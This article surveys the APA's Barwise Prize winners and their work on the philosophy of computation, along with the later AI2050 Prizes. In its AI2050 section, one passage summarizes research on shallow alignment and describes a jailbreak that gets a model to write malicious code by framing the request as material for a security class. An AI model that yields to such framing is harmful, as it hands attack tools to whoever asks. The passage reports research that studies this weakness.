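Rapaport used the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936, to explain what "computed" means. The machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. Rapaport summarized its language as two nouns (0 and 1), three verbs (move, print, halt) and three rules of grammar, which allow the machine to perform actions in sequence, choose between them and repeat them. Suppose the tape reads 1100, with the two 1s standing for the number two. The machine moves right for as long as it reads a 1, prints a 1 over the first 0 and halts. The tape now reads 1110, so the machine has added one.

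According to the Church–Turing thesis, anything that can be computed can be computed with this small vocabulary. Some tasks cannot be done with it. For example, no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

### Bringsjord's objection

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, replied in the fall 2018 newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. He complained that Rapaport had described computing as "do this step, then that step". In Bringsjord's view, computation is only a part of reasoning, which makes computer science a small part of logic.

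His evidence was logic programming, in which the programmer writes statements instead of steps. Someone might enter "Anna is Ben's parent", "Ben is Clara's parent" and "a parent's parent is a grandparent", then ask whether Anna is Clara's grandparent. Running the program consists entirely of deducing the answer. Bringsjord added that a programmer who writes out steps must still show that they give the right result, which only reasoning can do. He asked why one shouldn't start with reasoning.

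Rapaport agreed that computing can be treated as logic, but not that it is "nothing more". Mathematicians have several definitions of computation, some in terms of functions and others in terms of steps, and all define the same class of computable functions. Rapaport and his students found the definitions in terms of steps clearer. He added that the logician Kurt Gödel found Turing's machines more convincing than his own recursive functions. Robin Hill, a former student who interviewed Rapaport for the same issue, went further, holding that an algorithm is essentially a set of instructions and that a logic-programming language also carries out steps underneath. Rapaport replied that one can write the same algorithm in either style.

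The equivalence of the definitions supports Rapaport, since it gives no more reason to say that computing is "really" logic than to say it is "really" procedures. Bringsjord's point about correctness is harder to answer, but it concerns how people should check programs and teach the subject. Bridge builders also need mathematics to show that a bridge will stand, but bridge building is not part of mathematics.

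The two also disagreed about understanding. Rapaport had long held that a system can grasp meanings just by relating symbols to one another. In his example, some of a person's neurons represent the word "hamburger" and others represent the hamburger the person sees. Both sets belong to one network, so the link between word and thing is inside a single system, and a computer could have such a link too. Bringsjord replied that all this could happen without any awareness of a hamburger. He drew on John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Rapaport's account explains how a system could use a word correctly, but it persuades only those who already doubt that understanding requires conscious experience.

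### Zalta and Copeland

Edward Zalta of Stanford University won the prize in 2016. He is a founder and the principal editor of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The committee's chair, Marcello Guarini, also praised his work in computational metaphysics, which uses computers to check and find arguments about what exists.

In a 2011 article, Zalta and the philosopher Paul Oppenheimer gave a theorem-proving program their version of an argument for the existence of God by Anselm, an eleventh-century monk. Anselm defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. He reasoned that if such a being did not exist, one could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition. Zalta and Oppenheimer had needed three premises besides the rules of logic, but the program found a proof that used only the premise that if that being doesn't exist, then something greater is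 conceivable. Doubters can see from this result exactly which premise to attack, though it doesn't show that God exists.

Zalta had known Barwise personally, though the committee didn't know this when it chose him. He agreed to accept the prize at the Eastern Division meeting of 2018.

The citation for Jack Copeland, the 2017 recipient, calls him "the world-wide expert on Alan Turing", according to the University of Queensland's *Professor Jack Copeland*. Copeland, who teaches at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, argued that Turing's version of the Church–Turing thesis describes what a human clerk can work out with pencil and paper by following rules. Many writers misread the thesis as saying that no machine could compute more than a Turing machine, but whether some physical device could do so is a separate question. Copeland and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot introduced the word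 "hypercomputation" for computing beyond what a Turing machine can do.

Copeland's distinction helps clarify another disagreement between Bringsjord and Rapaport. Bringsjord called it irrational to remain neutral about hypercomputation, because mathematicians have precisely defined machines that complete infinitely many steps and then continue. Rapaport was more interested in cases Turing had covered, in which a machine consults an outside source, as a program does when it waits for a user to type. Bringsjord's machines are mathematically sound, as he says. But no clerk could complete infinitely many steps, so the machines don't refute Turing's thesis, and defining them doesn't show that anyone could build one.

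Copeland and Proudfoot also wrote *Turing's Mystery Machine* (2019) for the committee's newsletter. In a 1949 discussion, Turing mentioned a machine whose program would in practice be "impossible to find", even after a thousand years of study. He used the example against an argument that artificial intelligence is impossible. If observers can fail to find a machine's rules, then failing to find rules behind human behavior doesn't show that people aren't machines. Copeland and Proudfoot suggest that the program imitated a cipher device and may have come from Turing's postwar work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It is unclear whether the article began as Copeland's Barwise lecture.

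### Piccinini on physical computation

Gualtiero Piccinini of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, the 2018 recipient, wanted to know why a laptop is a computer and a rock is not. Both are physical objects, unlike a Turing machine, which is a mathematical idea.

On one simple account, an object computes if its physical states can be matched with the stages of a calculation. But with enough effort, someone can find such a match for almost anything. A rock warming in the sun passes through many states, and if someone labels an early one "2 + 2" and a later one "4", the rock has apparently done a sum. The account therefore leads toward pancomputationalism, the view that every physical process is a computation.

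In *Physical Computation* (2015), Piccinini set stricter conditions, which he called a mechanistic account:

1. The object is a mechanism, meaning a set of organized parts that together produce what the whole does.
2. The mechanism has a function, something it is supposed to do, so it can also go wrong.
3. Its function is to turn inputs into outputs according to a rule. The inputs and outputs are physical states, such as voltages, and the rule may also take account of the object's internal state.
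4. The rule is "medium-independent". It depends only on differences between those states, such as high and low, and not on what they are made of.

A pocket calculator meets all four. Its circuits are organized parts, and their function is to turn the patterns of voltage for 2 and 3 into the pattern for 5. The rule depends only on which positions are high and which are low, so an engineer could build a calculator that follows the same rule with gears or water valves. If the display shows 6, the calculator has computed incorrectly.

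A stomach meets the first two conditions because it has organized parts and a function, and it can fail. It also turns inputs into outputs in a regular way, but the rule concerns particular substances, because acid and enzymes have to break down actual protein. Water valves that went through the same pattern of changes wouldn't digest anything, so the stomach fails the fourth condition and doesn't compute. The rock fails an earlier condition, since it has no function and nothing would count as its getting the sum wrong.

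Piccinini did not require a machine's states to stand for anything, so on his account a machine that sorts meaningless strings of letters still computes. Oron Shagrir, the 2024 recipient, takes a different view. Because Piccinini does not require meaning, he also separates computation from the processing of meaningful information, as Rapaport noted in his lecture when he discussed Barwise's definition.

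The condition about function is easier to dispute than the rest of the account. Piccinini ties functions to the goals of living things. A calculator that formed by chance on a lifeless planet would therefore compute nothing, even if it worked exactly like a manufactured one. Some readers will find that odd, but without the condition it is hard to say what a miscalculation is.

In the American Philosophical Association's announcement, Guarini said that this account and Piccinini's work on cognition had deepened the understanding of physical computation and information processing. He also credited Piccinini with helping to integrate psychology and neuroscience. Piccinini had joined the committee by spring 2017, and it is unclear from the announcement whether he was still a member when the committee chose him. He had won IACAP's early-career award only in 2014 and told his university that he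 had not expected a "lifelong" prize so soon. By then he was writing a critical book on pancomputationalism with Neal Anderson of the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

### Boden and Sloman

The last two recipients of the period were colleagues at the University of Sussex, where they helped develop the world's first academic program in cognitive science. Margaret Boden, who won in 2019, had degrees in medical sciences, philosophy and psychology, according to Daily Nous' *Boden Wins Barwise Prize*. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she used ideas from computing to distinguish three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style, as when a composer writes another fugue. Transformational creativity changes the style's rules. One of her examples was the chemist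 August Kekulé, who proposed that the atoms of benzene form a ring when chemists had been thinking in terms of open chains. Critics can use these distinctions to ask which kind of creativity a program shows, instead of arguing about whether computers are "really" creative.

Aaron Sloman, the 2020 recipient, moved from mathematics to philosophy as a graduate student in 1959. He joined the University of Birmingham in 1991 and continued his research there after formally retiring in 2001, according to the university's *Professor receives prestigious award for research*. His lifelong project was to explain what Kant got right about mathematics. Kant thought people could discover mathematical truths that hold without exception, and that this required more than definitions and logic.

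Sloman liked an example from a former student, Mary Pardoe. A pencil is laid along one side of a triangle and rotated through each of the three angles in turn. It ends up on the side where it began but points the opposite way, so the angles must add up to half a full turn. A person can see that this works for every flat triangle without measuring any of them. Sloman asked what kind of process in a brain makes this possible and how it evolved. He suspected that the chemistry of living things matters, and the American Philosophical Association cited his criticism of the idea that conscious thinking is just computing. Computers now prove very hard theorems, but that does not settle his question about how people and other animals reason.

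Sloman also influenced Rapaport, an earlier winner. In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), Sloman compared a philosopher of mind who knew no artificial intelligence to a philosopher of physics who knew no quantum mechanics. Rapaport read the remark in a review by Douglas Hofstadter, the 2011 recipient, and it prompted him to study AI at Buffalo.

### The end of the committee

The APA had scheduled the committee that chose these recipients to dissolve on 30 June 2020, Guarini and the vice-chair, Peter Boltuc, wrote in the fall 2018 newsletter. They also published a late attempt to rewrite the committee's official charge, which still covered only the use of computers in the profession. The committee had been asked to revise the charge years earlier. Its members had debated it since at least 2006 but never finished because, the two wrote, they had too many good ideas.

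Guarini and Boltuc argued that the committee had long been doing much more. Its newsletter covered robots, data ethics and the philosophy of AI, and published authors from other disciplines. Members had written statements on open-access publishing and massive online courses, and had advised the APA on job interviews by Skype. In 2018 the committee organized sessions at all three divisional meetings. The new charge they drafted was to provide forums for the "critical and creative examination" of information, computation and related technologies, for readers inside and outside philosophy.

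Guarini and Boltuc did not give the APA's reasons for the closure, and the association does not appear to have published any. In their letter, they argue well that the work was worth doing, but less convincingly that an APA committee had to do it. IACAP already ran conferences on the same subjects, and Guarini and Boltuc themselves asked whether the work might continue outside the APA.

The American Philosophical Association (2020) announced the newsletter's spring 2020 issue on 29 April. The issue looks like a farewell, since it consisted almost entirely of papers from the archives, including James Moor's lecture on robot ethics and an article by Sloman on motivation. On 22 May, the association named Sloman as that year's recipient (*APA Announces Spring 2020 Prize Winners*, 2020), the last before the committee's planned closing date of 30 June. The committee very probably closed then, though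 the APA seems to have issued no notice of it.

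## Recipients, lectures and selection since 2021

The APA kept awarding the prize after the committee's planned closing date, but it does not appear to have said publicly who now chooses the recipients. For Ben Goertzel, *APA announces Spring 2021 prize winners* (2021) lists only the prize, his name and his company. The APA was just as brief about Dana Scott and Shannon Vallor in December 2025. IACAP still links the prize to the committee, but its list of recipients stops at 2018, so that description is probably out of date too.

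The APA's Committee on Lectures, Publications, and Research may well have taken over the Barwise Prize, but that is a guess. The best evidence is that this committee appoints the selection committee for a newer APA award, the AI2050 Prizes for work on artificial intelligence, according to rules reproduced on the grant-listing site Granted AI. The site also copied part of the APA website's menu, which lists about a dozen committees, none of them on philosophy and computers. It is also unclear whether a recipient must now belong to the APA.

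The American Philosophical Association (APA) lists five announcements since 2021 under the prize's name, two from May and three from December. By early December 2026, it had apparently not named a recipient for 2027. *APA announces spring 2026 prize winners* (2026) includes several lectures for 2027 but no Barwise Prize, and the association usually announces its fall prizes in December.

### Goertzel and Etchemendy

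Goertzel, the 2021 recipient, was the first to come from a company instead of a university. According to Goertzel (2021), he has a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University and wrote his dissertation on optimization. He runs SingularityNET, which the Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel* describes as a blockchain-based AI platform company. He also helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", the title of a book he co-edited in 2007. The term refers to a machine that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks people can, unlike one built only for chess or translation.

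Goertzel's main idea for building such a machine is "cognitive synergy", in which several processes work on one shared store of knowledge and help each other when they get stuck. Suppose the machine has to work out why some houseplants are dying. On its own, a reasoning process would have thousands of facts to combine and would never finish. An attention process shortens the search by giving priority to facts about light and water. A pattern-finding process finds that the plants near the radiator died first, which gives the reasoning process a new hypothesis.

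Goertzel's OpenCog project tried to build this architecture, but large neural networks trained on text have come much closer to general intelligence. In 2023 he argued that incremental improvements to language models would not be enough to reach human-level intelligence. Developers have since given the models search tools, external memory and programs that check their answers, which fits his view that different processes can help one another. But these systems still rely mainly on the neural network, which did not have that role in his design.

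John Etchemendy, the 2022 recipient and Barwise's co-author on *Language, Proof and Logic*, was Stanford's provost from 2000 to 2017. He then helped found the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. His best-known philosophical book, *The Concept of Logical Consequence* (1990), criticizes the standard account of what makes an argument valid.

The account goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski. To test the argument "all whales are mammals, Moby is a whale, so Moby is a mammal", Tarski would keep the meanings of logical words, such as "all", fixed and let the other words mean anything. The argument is valid if no reinterpretation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. A sentence is a truth of logic if it is true on every reinterpretation.

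Etchemendy objected that Tarski's test makes logic depend on what happens to exist. Logicians can express "there are at most a million things" using only logical words, so the test can vary only which things are under discussion. If the universe contained fewer than a million things, no choice of them would make the sentence false, and the test would count it as a truth of logic. This doesn't happen in practice because logicians draw their examples from set theory, which supplies infinitely many objects. Etchemendy complained that the test then gets the right answer because of an assumption from outside logic. Defenders of Tarski reply that mathematical objects exist necessarily, so the test could never have given the wrong answer. That reply protects the test's results, but it doesn't explain why a valid argument guarantees its conclusion, which is what Etchemendy wanted to know.

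### Gramelsberger's lecture in New York

Gabriele Gramelsberger, the 2023 recipient, directs a research center at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. She gave her Barwise lecture on 9 January 2025 at the Eastern Division meeting in New York, in a session chaired by Robin Hill. Kasprowicz's *Towards a Philosophy of Digitality*, published on the center's website, describes the lecture in detail. It appears to be the only detailed account of any Barwise lecture since 2021.

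Her title was "Philosophy of Digitality: The Origin of the Digital in Modern Philosophy", and she began her account well before the first computers. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes advised readers to divide a hard problem into smaller ones and solve them in order. Traditional logic had mostly dealt with whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Gramelsberger argued that Descartes also treated thinking as a process of discrete steps that a person has to carry out properly.

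She found the same pattern in the General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The program compared the current situation with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If something prevented that action, the program treated removing the obstacle as a smaller problem to solve first. Newell and Simon compared this to a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. Driving would cover the distance, but the car won't start, so the parent first needs a new battery.

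In Gramelsberger's account, Leibniz took the next step by putting thought into symbols. He wanted an artificial language of arithmetic, algebra and logic in which relations between signs would match relations between things. In one of his schemes, each concept has a number. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", defined as "rational animal", is their product, 6. To check that all humans are animals, one divides 6 by 2 and finds no remainder. This turns a question about the nature of things into a calculation, whose rules a machine can follow as well as a person can. Gramelsberger saw Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century computers as the result.

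The step from Leibniz to Babbage is easy to accept, since Leibniz built a calculating machine himself. Descartes fits the history less well. He may be a forerunner of step-by-step problem solving, but he expected the thinker to see clearly that each step was true, and he argued in the same book that no machine could give sensible answers to whatever people said to it.

The second half of the lecture was about the present. With more than five billion smartphones in the world, Gramelsberger said, philosophers also have to describe digital machines as part of everyday experience. She thought these machines were new because they work on people's affects, reactions that begin below the level of conscious attention, and not because they use discrete symbols, since letters and numerals are discrete too. Social media trigger affects in order to stir up emotions. For example, someone might open an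 app to read one message and still be scrolling through angry posts an hour later, without having decided to.

Gramelsberger explained the danger with an idea from the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who called human beings "eccentric" because they can step back and see themselves from outside. She feared that smartphone users are losing this ability. They stay in one place while emotionally charged messages go by, and their reactions produce more data for the companies that own the platforms.

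Zed Adams, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York, responded with three questions. He asked how the analog and the digital are related, what becomes of the copy in a digital age, and how to describe the role of affect in smartphone culture. The first question matters for Gramelsberger's history because, if "digital" just means "made of discrete units", the alphabet was digital thousands of years before Descartes. The second is harder than it looks, because a photocopy of a photocopy gets worse, while a copied file is identical to the first and nothing in either file marks it as the original.

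Audience members questioned the distinction between affect and emotion. One suggestion was to start by describing the simple but overwhelming reactions people have to social media apps. That would help because whether apps trigger reactions below the level of attention is partly a factual question. According to Kasprowicz's report, Gramelsberger offered concepts for describing the problem more than evidence of its extent.

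### Shagrir on what a device computes

Oron Shagrir of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem received the 2024 prize at the same New York meeting. He disagrees with Piccinini, who held that a machine can compute even if its states represent nothing. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Shagrir argued that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent.

One of his arguments uses a device with two input wires and one output wire, each of which can carry a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe the device as working with 0s and 1s, an engineer has to decide which voltages count as 1.

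| Input voltages | Output voltage | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If only high counts as 1, the output is 1 when both inputs are 1, so the device computes "and". If medium also counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". The voltages are the same either way. In a bank vault, a high voltage might mean that a manager has turned a key, and the device would check whether both managers have done so. In a house with smoke detectors in two rooms, a medium or high voltage might mean smoke, and the device would check whether there is smoke in either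 room. Shagrir concludes that the device's physical behavior doesn't determine whether it computes "and" or "or".

Piccinini answers by looking at what the device is connected to. If the vault's lock opens only at a high voltage and the fire alarm sounds at a medium one, the wiring determines which function the device computes, without reference to meaning. Other critics say that the device really computes the three-valued function in the first two columns of the table, and that "and" and "or" are just two ways to simplify it.

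Shagrir's view is more persuasive for brains, where nobody has a labeled wiring diagram. One group of neurons helps hold the eyes still by turning signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position, an operation mathematicians call integration. Neuroscientists identified the operation by asking what the signals stood for. But a critic can accept this and say that the signals' meaning helped neuroscientists find the computation without being part of it.

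### Scott and Vallor

Scott was 93 when the APA named him. He had shared the 1976 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Michael Rabin for their 1959 paper on finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string of symbols and whose only memory is a fixed number of internal states. In an ordinary automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the new state. Rabin and Scott introduced a nondeterministic version, in which the same state and symbol may allow several new states. It accepts a string if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state.

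Suppose the machine should accept strings of 0s and 1s whose second-to-last symbol is 1. A nondeterministic machine can do this with three states:

- In state A it waits. Whenever it reads a 1, it may stay in A or guess that this is the second-to-last symbol and move to B.
- From B, any symbol takes it to C.
- C is the accepting state. If another symbol follows, the guess was wrong and that series of choices fails.

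Rabin and Scott proved that an ordinary machine can always do the same job by keeping track of every state the guessing machine could be in. For the string 0110, the possible states after each symbol are {A}, {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {A, C}. The last set contains C, so the machine accepts. Only these four sets can arise, so the ordinary machine needs four states, one for each set.

An ordinary machine needs at most 2ⁿ states to replace a guessing machine with *n* states. For example, a guessing machine needs 11 states to check whether the tenth symbol from the end is a 1, while an ordinary one needs 1,024. Guessing can therefore make finite automata smaller, but it doesn't let them recognize anything that ordinary ones can't.

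Scott also found a way to define what a program means independently of the steps it carries out. This was difficult because a program can take any program as input, including itself. If programs are functions, this seems to require a collection that contains every function from the collection to itself, and there are always too many such functions to fit. In 1969 Scott solved the problem by admitting only functions for which any finite part of the output depends on only a finite part of the input. Every function that a computer can carry out meets this condition, and the functions that meet it are few enough to fit in the collection. The resulting subject, domain theory, became a standard tool for reasoning about programming languages.

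Vallor, the 2026 recipient, holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh's Futures Institute. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compared AI systems to mirrors because they learn from records of what people have said and done and reflect the patterns in those records. The result can look like a mind without being one, just as a reflection can look like a person. It also omits whatever the records omit and can magnify what is most common in them.

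Vallor is most worried about people using such systems to decide what to do next. Amazon once tested a recruiting program trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and the company abandoned it. A firm relying on such a program would keep hiring the same kinds of people. Vallor thinks people facing new problems, such as climate change, need to imagine ways of living that are not in records of the past, and that they may lose the ability to do so if they leave their judgments to machines.

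One objection to Vallor's argument is that AI systems do more than reflect past human behavior. Programs that learn by trial and error, with a check on each result, have found moves in Go and proofs in mathematics that no person had produced. Developers can also train a model to avoid a bias in its data, which is often easier than changing the habits of a whole company. The first point weakens Vallor's argument less than the second does. Go and mathematics have a clear test of success, but there is none for how people should live, so a machine's standards on that question still have to come from human beings. Those standards need not be the average of past behavior, however, and a developer who chooses better ones is doing more than reflecting that behavior.

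Neither Scott nor Vallor seems to have a publicly announced title or date for a Barwise lecture.

### The AI2050 Prizes

The Barwise Prize is no longer the APA's only award in this area. The American Philosophical Association's *APA announces new AI2050 Prizes* (2024) introduced two annual prizes of $10,000 each, one for an early-career researcher and one for an established researcher. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds them. The winning work must address a problem on the organization's "Hard Problems" list, which sets out what people need to solve for AI to benefit society by 2050.

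The Barwise Prize honors decades of work on any part of philosophy and computing. An AI2050 Prize goes to one article or book chapter published within the previous five years, according to Granted AI. Authors may be from any discipline but must be APA members. They can nominate themselves if another member writes in support.

The first winners in the American Philosophical Association's *APA announces Fall 2024 prize winners* (2024) were Brian Hedden and Deborah Hellman, who had both written about whether algorithms treat groups fairly. Hellman argued that a program may be unfair if its balance of false alarms and missed cases differs between groups. Hedden, who reached a rather different conclusion, imagined people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A program that predicts from the labels alone treats everyone fairly, yet its error rates can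 differ between the rooms because the coins differ.

The 2025 early-career prize went to Raphaël Millière of Oxford for "Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment". Developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Millière argued that this training can produce only superficial habits. An attacker can exploit conflicts between the three norms, for example by asking for malicious code as material for a security class, so that refusing looks unhelpful. The selection committee praised his "detailed knowledge about language model training", according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*.

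Mathias Risse of Harvard won the established researcher's prize for a chapter on moral status and political membership. The chapter is about the place artificial beings might one day have in a political community.

Despite the new money, Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University thinks philosophers are not involved enough in public discussion of AI. Weinberg (2026) quoted him in October, in *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, on the launch of an annual book series and conference that he will edit and help to run. Lazar said that the philosophy of AI and computing "has often sat on the margins of the discipline", apart from some work in logic and the philosophy of mind. He thought this was partly because many philosophers working on AI had no real community.

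The APA's fall 2025 prizes suggest this is changing. Besides the two Barwise and two AI2050 winners, they included an op-ed about ChatGPT and a work on autonomous weapons, both in competitions open to other subjects. But prizes are a weaker sign of a field's standing than jobs and space in the leading journals. The CAP conferences had also given philosophers of computing a community since 1986, so Lazar's complaint may apply more to mainstream philosophy than to the people around IACAP.

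### Women recipients and the Covey Award

Five of the 24 Barwise recipients are women: Johnson, Nissenbaum, Boden, Gramelsberger and Vallor. Gramelsberger was the fourth woman to win, although Kasprowicz calls her the third.

Ten of the 16 people who had received IACAP's Covey Award by 2025 have also won the Barwise Prize.

| Recipient | Barwise Prize | Covey Award |
|---|---|---|
| Deborah G. Johnson | 2004 | 2018 |
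| Terrell Ward Bynum | 2008 | 2011 |
| Luciano Floridi | 2009 | 2012 |
| Helen Nissenbaum | 2014 | 2021 |
| William J. Rapaport | 2015 | 2015 |
| Edward N. Zalta | 2016 | 2009 |
| B. Jack Copeland | 2017 | 2016 |
| Margaret Boden | 2019 | 2013 |
| Oron Shagrir | 2024 | 2023 |
| Shannon Vallor | 2026 | 2022 |

Of the ten people who have won both awards, four won the Barwise Prize first, five won the Covey Award first, and Rapaport's two awards are from the same year. Gramelsberger is the only woman of the five with a Barwise Prize who has not won the Covey Award.
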